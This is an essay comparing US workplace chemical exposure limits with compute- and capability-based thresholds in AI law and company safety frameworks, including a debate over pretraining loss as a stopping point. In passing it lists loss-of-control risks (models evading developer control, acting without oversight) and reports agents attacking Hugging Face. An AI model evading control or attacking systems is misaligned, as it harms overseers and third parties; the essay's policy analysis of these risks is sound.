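# What workplace chemical exposure limits suggest for regulating dangerous AI capabilities

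## How exposure limits and AI thresholds work

A permissible exposure limit (PEL) is the highest concentration of a substance that US law allows in the air a worker breathes, usually averaged over an eight-hour shift. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces PELs for about 470 substances and adopted most of them in 1971. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have begun to write similar rules for artificial intelligence. These rules set a threshold, expressed as an amount of computation or as a dangerous ability, beyond which a model's developer must take stated precautions. In both cases, someone has to choose a point on a continuous scale, defend the choice, and find a way to tell whether a workplace or model is past it. OSHA has more than fifty years' experience of this, much of it discouraging. The more closely a dangerous ability resembles a toxic substance,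 the more that experience can help people who write or judge AI thresholds.

### Hazard, exposure and the three kinds of limit

Industrial hygienists, who measure and control what workers breathe and touch, distinguish hazard from exposure. Hazard is the harm a substance can do. Benzene, a solvent and a component of petrol, is hazardous even in a sealed drum because it can cause leukaemia. Exposure is how much of the substance reaches a person. *Sharks and Swimmers*, an explainer from the American Industrial Hygiene Association (AIHA), treats exposure as concentration multiplied by time, and as the key to risk, the likelihood that the harm will occur. A sealed drum of benzene poses little risk, while an open tank in a badly ventilated shed poses a good deal to someone who works beside it all week.

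A PEL limits only workers' exposure to a chemical. An employer may still use benzene, which remains just as toxic, but has to keep its concentration in the worker's breathing zone below the limit, for instance by enclosing the process or improving the ventilation. If an inspector finds a concentration above the limit, OSHA can issue a citation with a civil penalty (Howard 2005, *Setting Occupational Exposure Limits*). Howard, who was then director of the federal research agency for workplace health, sorts limits in that article by the period over which they apply.

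The commonest type is the time-weighted average: the mean concentration over a shift, with each level weighted by how long it lasted. If a worker spends time T₁ at concentration C₁, T₂ at C₂ and so on, the eight-hour average is

(C₁T₁ + C₂T₂ + … + CₙTₙ) / 8.

OSHA's limit for carbon monoxide is 50 parts per million (ppm), averaged over eight hours. A garage mechanic who spends two hours at 120 ppm and six hours at 20 ppm averages (240 + 120) / 8 = 45 ppm, so the employer has complied even though the air held more than twice the limit for two hours. Such an average suits harm that builds up over a working life, which Howard puts at thirty to forty years.

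Some substances cause harm faster, so a short-term exposure limit caps their average concentration over a brief period, often fifteen minutes. Formaldehyde, which irritates the eyes and throat within minutes, has an eight-hour limit of 0.75 ppm and a fifteen-minute limit of 2 ppm. A ceiling is stricter because the concentration must never exceed it, even briefly. Chlorine gas, for example, has a ceiling of 1 ppm.

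Some of these limits come with a lower threshold called the action level, often half the PEL. Benzene, for example, has a PEL of 1 ppm and an action level of 0.5 ppm. An employer whose workplace reaches the action level is still within the limit but must start to monitor the air regularly and offer medical examinations. OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), a request for public comment on the whole system, reports that only about 30 substances have a comprehensive standard that adds requirements such as air sampling, medical monitoring and training. For most of the others, the law sets only an exposure limit, listed in a table.

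### Who sets the limits

OSHA's authority comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Section 6(b)(5) requires the Secretary of Labor to set the standard that best ensures that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health or functional capacity", even after regular exposure over a working life. The same sentence qualifies this goal with the words "to the extent feasible", and a good deal of later litigation was about how to reconcile the two.

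Two other bodies publish nonbinding limits. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the research agency that Howard directed, sends recommended exposure limits (RELs) to OSHA for use in developing enforceable rules. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH) is, despite its name, a private association. Its threshold limit values (TLVs) are the concentrations at which it believes nearly all workers can be exposed daily without ill effect. NIOSH takes some account of whether industry has the technology to meet its limits. ACGIH considers only health, so it warns against turning a TLV into law without separately considering cost and technical options. Most PELs nevertheless began as TLVs, and Howard points out that OSHA can adopt a TLV by changing its name and legal effect while keeping the same number.

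A state may also run its own workplace safety programme if it protects workers at least as well as the federal one. When Howard wrote, 26 states did so, covering about 40 percent of the national workforce. California has the longest list of limits of these states, some stricter than OSHA's, and enforces them only within its borders. OSHA now prints the Californian, NIOSH and ACGIH limits beside its own and advises employers to consider them, because it regards many of its own as out of date. A safety manager may therefore find four different limits for one solvent, one or two of which are legally binding.

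### What an AI threshold measures and what it triggers

Most thresholds in current AI law are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and a California statute of 2025 set its at 10²⁶. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it does not directly measure what the finished model can do.

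The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers, defines capability thresholds as specific capabilities at which a model may pose unacceptable risk to society without mitigation. An example would be the ability to give a person without scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. Developers set these thresholds for themselves in published safety frameworks, which also describe the tests they run and the safeguards they will have in place if a model reaches a threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a 2025 meeting that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD convened, notes that the frameworks tend to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's capacity to act autonomously.

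A regulator could in principle start with a risk threshold by deciding how much expected harm society should tolerate. It would then trace how a model might cause that harm and work out the level of ability at which the total expected harm would exceed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum sees promise in this approach but considers it much harder for AI than for older industries, which have accident records and failure modes that engineers understand.

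Crossing an AI threshold usually imposes duties on the developer. Under the EU's law, the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the serious risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Outright prohibition is rare even in proposals. Under one proposed US framework, discussed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a government centre must evaluate each frontier model before release but cannot stop the release, and the developer may go ahead if the centre misses its deadline. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), however, the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models, on criteria it has not specified. Those interventions are closer to a ban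 than anything in the statutes, but they involve no published threshold that a developer could stay below.

This suggests that an AI threshold is more like OSHA's action level than a PEL. An employer must not exceed a PEL, but a developer may normally exceed a compute or capability threshold, which triggers obligations. The company frameworks also roughly resemble the TLVs, because private bodies set the thresholds and governments then give them legal weight. Three states had passed laws on such frameworks by August 2026, and ARI wants Congress to hold every covered developer's framework to federal minimum standards.

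A second mismatch is that a PEL limits exposure to a hazard, while a capability threshold describes the hazard itself, meaning what a model can do under test. For AI, safeguards limit the exposure. When a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, restricts who may use it or protects the underlying files from theft, the dangerous ability may still exist, but fewer of the people who would misuse it can reach it. The distinction between hazard and exposure is less clear when the feared harm comes from an AI agent's own actions, because that harm doesn't depend on an outsider gaining access. Chemicals pose no equivalent problem, since a chemical in a closed vessel can't act on its own.

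### Earlier comparisons with hazardous substances

People looking for precedents for AI thresholds usually turn to other industries. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Participants at the 2025 meeting doubted that anyone could set such a figure for AI, because the systems are new, general-purpose and constantly changing, and there are few past incidents to count. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also young when it started to discuss thresholds. That reply is fair on timing but doesn't address the general-purpose character of AI.

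Writers who apply chemical regulation to AI have mostly borrowed registration. *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (Dodds, 2020) offers a thought experiment based on REACH, the EU regulation under which companies must register the chemicals they make or import. Under its "no data, no market" principle, the company must supply the evidence of safety. REACH also pushes firms that register the same substance to share test results and costs, chiefly to spare laboratory animals. Dodds imagines the same for well-defined uses of AI such as facial recognition, with registered systems, agreed test protocols and pooled data. Dodds also notes that some uses may deserve a ban instead of registration, and that sharing works only where many systems need similar data.

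McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, turn the idea into a detailed proposal, with REACH as one precedent among several. Developers would not need a licence, but before deployment they would report a model's size, training compute, data and test results to a national registry. Businesses could use only registered models. REACH applies from one tonne of a substance per year. Tonnage is a poor guide to toxicity, but it is easy to check and roughly tracks how widely a substance will spread. Lawmakers use training compute for similar reasons. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a study of models that companies use in-house, examines how REACH treats scientific research conducted below one tonne and under controlled conditions.

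The closest borrowing to an exposure limit is in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of what companies do with models before release. A US manufacturer that wants to test-market a new chemical without the usual notice must apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state the maximum quantity it will make and the maximum numbers of people who will receive the chemical and be exposed to it during the test. Based on this rule, the study recommends that AI companies write internal policies specifying which staff may use a powerful new model and for what purpose. The EPA rule limits how many people come into contact with the hazard without changing the hazard itself. A permissible exposure limit (PEL) also restricts contact, but it caps the concentration of a chemical rather than the number of people exposed.

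*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, searched for regulators worth studying by scoring US federal agencies on five measures: the volume of restrictive language in their rules, the share of staff with doctorates, large fines on big companies, and how often their rules mention risk assessment and uncertainty. The EPA came first by a wide margin. OSHA was at the 94th percentile, just below the cut-off of 95, so the paper did not profile it. The part of OSHA's rulebook that contains the PELs ranked among the highest-scoring regulations, but almost entirely because of its volume of restrictive language; the search found 25 references to risk assessment in it and one to uncertainty. Of the five experts interviewed, one thought OSHA was possibly good at enforcement and another called it bad. Counting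 words is a crude way to judge relevance (a rule on train horns also scored near the top), and the paper presents the ranking only as a guide to where to look.

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) takes the science of exposure as its model. It borrows a distinction from air-pollution research between ambient exposure, the pollution everyone in a place shares, and personal exposure, what one individual takes in. A patient whose insurer uses an algorithm to decide claims has ambient exposure to AI even without ever opening a chatbot. The paper also borrows the idea of a dose-response relationship, the way harm changes with the amount of exposure, and describes its limits. Harm may not rise steadily with use of AI, since moderate use might do good and heavy use harm. In a year-long study of teenagers and chatbots, the chatbot itself would also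 change between measurements.

Miranda Bogen (2026), in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, makes the fullest case for using environmental health regulation as a guide. In the 1970s, she writes, US agencies drew very different risk estimates from the same studies because each had its own method for extrapolating from high doses to low ones. A 1983 National Research Council report made the process more consistent by separating risk assessment (how large is the harm, and how sure are we?) from risk management (what should we do about it?), and she wants AI policy to do the same. She also advises policymakers to expect a long fight over who controls the methods of measurement, to watch for harm that accumulates slowly, and to act on visible harms even when measurement is incomplete. Looser comparisons include Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it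 Better?*, which likens AI to a material that spread everywhere before anyone understood the damage.

Bogen lists the weaknesses of her analogy. The set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation doesn't change, while new AI models keep appearing and a small modification can change how safe a model is. Unlike limits on chemical exposure, restrictions on systems that produce text and images also raise questions of free expression.

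Almost nobody has written about PELs and AI thresholds together. Her point about small modifications matters more for PELs than for the registries and research methods that others have borrowed. Carbon monoxide starves the body of oxygen the same way it did in 1971. Scientists have learned more about many listed substances since then, but the substances have not changed, and an inspector can learn something about one factory from a measurement made in another. What a model can do depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out its abilities with better prompts, tools, further training or more computing time. A model that fell short of a threshold in the developer's tests may cross it months later when a user has better tools. Some of OSHA's arrangements, such as an action level set below the legal limit, do not obviously need a stable hazard to work, but a limit that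 stays the same for decades may well need one. The question for each part of the regime is whether it would transfer to AI or works only because toxicity is stable.

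## Choosing which hazards to list

A regulator must decide which hazards to list before it can set limits for them. OSHA made most of that decision in one day. According to FACOSH (2019), the advisory council on the safety of federal workers, OSHA adopted its permissible exposure limits (PELs) on 29 May 1971.

### How OSHA got its list

Section 6(a) of the 1970 Act gave OSHA two years to adopt established federal standards and national consensus standards as binding rules without the comment period and hearings that an ordinary rule requires. By OSHA's account, about 400 of the limits it adopted came from Labor Department rules under the Walsh-Healey Act, which applied to federal contractors, and about 25 more came from the American Standards Association. The department had based its limits on the 1968 list of TLVs, which ACGIH, a private association, had issued as advice. OSHA's adoption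 extended them to most private employers.

The list reflected what these bodies had assessed by the late 1960s, and Congress meant it as a starting point. A Senate report called it essential that the standards be "constantly improved and replaced as new knowledge and techniques are developed". After the two years, however, OSHA could set a limit only through full rulemaking, which requires showing that a substance poses a significant risk and that industry can meet the limit. OSHA reports that this process has since produced new PELs for 16 agents and standards for 13 carcinogens. The carcinogen standards require closed equipment, protective clothing and restricted areas instead of a PEL. Together these make up nearly all of OSHA's 30 or so comprehensive standards. OSHA tried to add 164 substances at once in 1989, but a court struck the rule down.

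In 1995 OSHA tried to choose its next targets systematically. Working with NIOSH, it picked out 60 priority substances, cut them to 20 and presented those at a meeting with industry and unions. Almost everyone agreed that the limits needed updating, but no group fully supported OSHA's approach. Many opposed having a priority list at all and complained that the agency had not been open about how it chose the chemicals. OSHA then studied seven of them in detail, including manganese and the dry-cleaning solvent perchloroethylene, but after several years it decided not to write a rule for any of them. Exposure to some had already fallen, or companies had introduced controls voluntarily, and for others the remaining analysis would have cost too much. Morrison reports in *Reaching the limit on PELs* that Adam Finkel, a former head of OSHA's health standards programmes, blames a shortage of staff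 who could study the economics. In 1971 OSHA had avoided the argument about what to include by adopting lists that others had made.

### Substances with no limit

In 2014 OSHA compared the 470 or so substances on its list with an industry estimate that some 8,300 chemicals are in commerce in significant amounts, which would put coverage at just under 6 percent. That percentage exaggerates the gap, because many of the 8,300 are harmless to breathe or rarely get into the air. But NIOSH, another federal agency, had nearly 700 recommended limits when Morrison wrote, around 2010. Even if those covered every substance on OSHA's list, more than 200 substances that NIOSH thought worth limiting would have no OSHA limit.

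If a substance has no PEL, an inspector has no legal limit to compare a measurement with. Diacetyl, a butter flavouring that has scarred the lungs of workers in microwave-popcorn factories, is a well-known example. The general duty clause still requires employers to deal with recognised serious hazards, and the safety data sheet for a hazardous chemical must show the TLV, if there is one, and any limit the manufacturer recommends. Many large companies also set internal limits. These protections all depend on someone having already noticed the hazard. OSHA also has to argue each general duty case on its facts.

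Some people who spoke to OSHA or Morrison wanted to rely less on lists. John Morawetz of the International Chemical Workers Union proposed that each workplace have a plan for finding and fixing its own hazards, which he thought would reveal new ones. Finkel suggested writing rules for industrial processes. A dry-cleaning standard, for example, could require machines that keep solvent away from workers, whatever the solvent is, so nobody would need to measure the air. There are similar ideas to both in AI policy.

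### The dangers that AI rules name

The lists in AI law are far shorter than OSHA's, and they consist of dangers instead of products. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), whose initials stand for general-purpose AI, is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code specifies four risks that every signatory with a sufficiently advanced model must assess:

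- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- large-scale cyberattacks
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four. They start from five broad types, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, and consider incidents, near misses and what similar models have done. This is close to Morawetz's plan for workplaces. The 2025 text was still current in October 2026, when the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out how to interpret part of it. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later,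 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California's SB 53 defines a single category, catastrophic risk (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). A risk qualifies if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately, but its drafters merged that definition into catastrophic risk, according to a California Assembly analysis. The law therefore lists dangerous acts and sets a minimum level of harm, and each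 developer decides which measured abilities would make those acts likely.

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this definition almost word for word. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California may go further, as its governor ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

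Company frameworks differ more from one another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Under its stated criteria, a listed risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list and left it to other company policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* five months later. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had formal thresholds only for CBRN weapons and automated AI research.

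| Danger | EU Code | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Company frameworks, 2025 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Listed | Listed | All three companies |
| Cyberattack | Listed | Listed only if the model acts without human oversight | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as evading control | Google DeepMind; OpenAI studies parts of it without a threshold |
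| Automated AI research | Listed as a source of risk, not as one of the four | Not listed | All three companies |
| Harmful manipulation | Listed | Not listed | Google DeepMind |

The lists agree most about weapons. They use the same word for cyberattacks but define it differently. The two state laws' definition seems to exclude attacks that a criminal directs step by step, however much a model helps. The EU's definition includes models that make it much easier for human attackers to do damage.

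The largest gap between the state laws and the companies is that the laws leave out automated AI research. A legislator could argue that research is not itself a harm, and that the laws would apply if a model built this way helped to make a weapon or escaped control. But a developer in California can comply with the state's law without publishing a threshold for the capability that might produce the other dangers fastest. The EU Code addresses this by listing automated research among 14 capabilities that may give rise to risk, and by counting the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models as a possible cause of lost control.

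### Chemicals and models as entries on a list

Toluene is identified by its molecular structure, so a factory manager can know what it is before opening the drum. People have often been late to discover a chemical's harms. OSHA, for example, acknowledges that its permissible exposure limits largely reflect acute effects and leave out newer research on chronic illness at lower doses. But each discovery about a substance applied at once to every workplace that used it.

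An AI model has no fixed identity of this kind. The Code's glossary allows for many versions of one model, which may differ in their fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose), tools and safeguards. Developers generally have to assess the risk from all the versions together. SB 53 leaves it to each large developer to explain how it decides that it has changed a model enough to require a new public report. Listing models by name would be like listing batches of solvent, each with a slightly different recipe.

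The full recipe would not reveal all of a model's abilities either, because developers discover some only by testing and some only after release. The Code therefore requires signatories to include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, keep monitoring a model once it is on the market, and leave a safety margin for abilities that improve after the assessment or that the tests failed to draw out.

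Like many chemicals, a single model also poses several hazards. Benzene causes dizziness at high concentrations and leukaemia after long exposure to lower ones. Better ventilation reduces both, because both depend on how much benzene a worker breathes. The safeguards on a model, however, are often specific to one hazard. Training a model to refuse questions about pathogens does not stop it from breaking into computers. The Code therefore requires separate risk tiers, defined by capability, for each of the four listed risks. A developer may find that a model is well below a tier for weapons but above one for cyberattack.

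OSHA has a rule for mixtures that AI law lacks. When workers breathe several substances whose effects add up, the employer divides each concentration by its limit and adds the results:

C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ.

Exposure to a mixture is illegal if the sum of each chemical's concentration divided by its limit exceeds 1. For example, the limits for the solvents toluene and xylene are 200 ppm and 100 ppm. A print worker who breathes 120 ppm of toluene and 50 ppm of xylene is under both limits, but the sum is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Dangerous AI abilities might combine in a similar way, since moderate hacking skill matters more in a model that can also work alone for days and hide what it is doing. But nobody has a formula for combining abilities. Adding works for solvents because toxicologists know that some of them harm the body in the same way, whereas abilities may multiply one another's effects.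 The Code requires developers to judge the overall risk as well as each risk separately, but lets them choose the method.

Another technique toxicologists use for large numbers of untested substances is read-across, whichzpredicts a chemical's toxicity from tested chemicals with a similar structure. OSHA asked for comments on it in 2014. In a rough counterpart, the Code lets a developer skip some of the work, such as independent external testing, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, allowing for trivial differences, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The method should work well for small or weaker variants, but it offers little help with models more capable than any before them, which are the ones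 that thresholds mainly concern.

All of this counts against listing models, but none of these laws lists models. Their defenders can reply that a short list of dangerous abilities should last longer than a list of products, because a new model does not make a new entry necessary, just as a rule against causing lung disease would not need amending for each new dust. The record so far gives this some support. New York adopted California's categories months after California enacted them, and the EU's four have lasted through more than a year of rapid progress. Companies can also translate between lists. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI, whose categories differ from the EU's, explained how its practices fit the Code.

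The categories last partly because they are so broad. An inspector checking for toluene knows exactly what to sample, but someone testing for "cyber offence" has little to go on until someone decides which attacks count, against what defences and with how much human help. The categories themselves are also unsettled, since one leading company removed persuasion from its list in the same year that another company and the EU added it to theirs. Listing abilities therefore avoids constant additions but moves much of the difficulty into the definitions and the tests. It may also favour dangers that are easy to test. OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable before it sets a threshold, which is sensible for a threshold, but hazards that cannot be measured still need attention.

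### Adopting a list quickly or building one slowly

A legislature that wants to regulate dangerous abilities can adopt an existing list, with its faults, or study each hazard before adding it. OSHA has done both. Within months of the Act's passage, it adopted limits for over 400 substances, most of which are still in force and still too weak. Studying hazards individually has produced better standards for about 30 substances. If Congress had required that method from the start, workers would have had no federal limit for most of the substances now on the list. This is a strong argument for adopting an existing list quickly, despite its faults.

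California and New York took something like the quick route. Both legislatures noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, and then required large developers to have one. Unlike OSHA in 1971, they did not adopt anyone's thresholds. Their laws look more like the rules for the 13 carcinogens, which list the hazard and require precautions without setting a numerical limit, but the state laws leave most of the precautions to the developer. An outdated entry on such a list should do less damage than an outdated PEL, because a company has no official number it can meet and then assume it has done enough.

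Leaving a hazard off the list could do more damage. Under the state laws, developers have no duty to assess a danger outside the definition of catastrophic risk, and neither law has a general duty clause that would cover it. A developer whose model became extremely good at manipulating voters would have nothing to report about it in California unless one of the listed acts was also involved. The EU lists that danger, so the developer would have to assess it there. The EU also requires developers to search for other dangers, so they might have to assess unlisted ones too. The EU's combination of a short list and a duty to search seems the better model, although it depends on companies looking hard for problems that would cost them money to find.

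OSHA's experience also suggests that the power to adopt a list quickly should not expire. For two years, the agency could adopt limits that others had set. After that, it had to justify every new limit in full, so it could not simply adopt ACGIH's values when they improved. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked the Commission to review it regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. New York's oversight office will report annually from 2028 and may recommend changes to the law, but the legislature would still have to add any new danger.

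## Choosing the quantity to limit

Besides identifying a hazard, a regulator has to choose which quantity to limit. For benzene, OSHA could have limited how much a factory buys, how fast vapour escapes from its tanks, or how much of the chemical is in workers' urine. It followed ACGIH and limited the concentration in the air that workers breathe, as it did for nearly every substance on its list. People who write AI rules also have several candidates, including the computing that goes into a model, its skill at predicting text and its scores on tests, but none of them works as well as concentration does.

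### Why concentration in air works

Concentration is easy to measure. A hygienist clips a small pump to a worker's collar, and the pump draws air at a known rate through a tube that traps the chemical. A laboratory then measures the amount trapped. At 0.05 litres a minute, the pump samples 24 litres in eight hours. If the tube holds nine milligrams of toluene, the concentration averaged 375 milligrams per cubic metre, or about 100 ppm, half of OSHA's limit. An inspector, the employer and a union's consultant can each repeat the measurement and should get roughly the same answer.

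An airborne concentration also means the same thing in every workplace. Toluene at 100 ppm is the same hazard in a print shop as in a paint factory, so evidence from one site applies to the other.

Finally, concentration has a stable causal relation to harm. More vapour in the air means more in the lungs and blood, and the body reacts to it much as it did fifty years ago. Causation matters because employers respond to limits. An employer who lowers the concentration, by whatever method, also lowers the dose. If the law limited something that merely tends to accompany harm, employers could reduce that without reducing the danger.

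Concentration is still a proxy. A labourer who breathes hard takes in more than a clerk in the same room, and some solvents also pass through the skin. The chemical form can matter too. OSHA's limit for hexavalent chromium is a hundredth of its limit for the trivalent form. But hygienists know about these errors and can correct for many of them, for example by setting a separate limit for each form of chromium.

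### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models above 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use the 10²⁶ threshold, but reserve their main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

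Compute does fairly well on measurement. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of pretraining, the first stage of training, at 6 × N × D operations. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need

6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

operations, just over the EU's threshold and far below California's. Large training runs are also hard to hide, because they need a great many chips and a lot of power, as Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out. The same paper notes that the EU and the former US rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. An OSHA inspector can bring a pump.

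The same number of training operations can produce different levels of ability. Biden's order accounted for this by setting a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. General-purpose models can also differ widely in ability for the same number of operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the count includes training after the first stage, though a commenter there argues that the largest Claude models may well exceed 10²⁶.

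McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models. He said it had left the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, outside regulation. Since June Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵, which McCandlish expects to affect his own company more than most others. Ansari cites a group of researchers who have instead recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. This disagreement among informed people may mean that training compute is the wrong quantity to limit.

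Compute is weakest on causation. It helps produce ability, but a developer can use less of it and keep the ability. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) draws on work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways to do this, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, and enlarging a trained model instead of building a large one from scratch. In these three cases, some of the ability comes from earlier training. Rules differ in how much of that earlier compute they count. SB 53 adds a developer's later training to the original run. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

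Distillation raises the same difficulty. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers to many questions, and the small model gains part of the large one's skill with a fraction of the operations. An early version of New York's bill tried to address this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

The fourth method needs no extra training. A developer or user can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best result. Ansari suggests that an ability which would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10²⁴ in one that works this way. The EU threshold and the former US one both exclude the computing done when a model is used. A model trained with a hundredth of the computing in the US threshold could therefore be as capable, on some tasks, as one above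 it. Ansari would still keep compute thresholds as a first screen for models that deserve closer review.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring the result of training instead of the resources it uses. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most modern AI techniques use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. How well the model predicts text should then be a good guide to everything built on it.

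To measure this, a developer takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability the model gave to each token before it appeared. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

and perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.904 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model is about as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two or three equally likely tokens.

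Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone. This is closer to a PEL than most AI thresholds are, because a developer above the limit would have to stop, not just take precautions. OpenAI published its own figures as a first step. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki puts the next important range at 0.68 to 0.70.

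Loss captures progress that a compute threshold misses, because better algorithms lower loss even when the number of operations stays the same. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the earlier rate and five or six months at the later one.

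Loss does not currently mean the same thing at every company. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure it on their own unpublished code, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. The way a model divides text into tokens also affects the result. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.90 per token and its tokens average four characters, while another has a loss of 0.95 and its tokens average four and a half. The second looks worse, but its loss per character is 0.211 against 0.225, so it predicts better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the leading companies. That seems right, and researchers already know how to adjust for differences in tokens, so this weakness looks repairable.

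On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to solve scientific problems or write code by rewarding good results. This objection is harder to resolve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures that Kaplan used. The capability index in the right-hand column is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark scores into one scale.

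| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose 22 points while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The pattern is milder in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss and score 130, 133 and 140.

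Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. A model that predicts text very well is probably quite capable, but one that predicts less well may have become just as capable through later training. A safety limit needs an upper bound on what a model can do. Workers need to know that air below an exposure limit is reasonably safe, and a loss above Pachocki's limit doesn't give that assurance about a model.

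OpenAI's longer record supports the same conclusion. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later (thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 therefore came from training after pretraining and from models that reason before they answer. Pretraining has since become important again.

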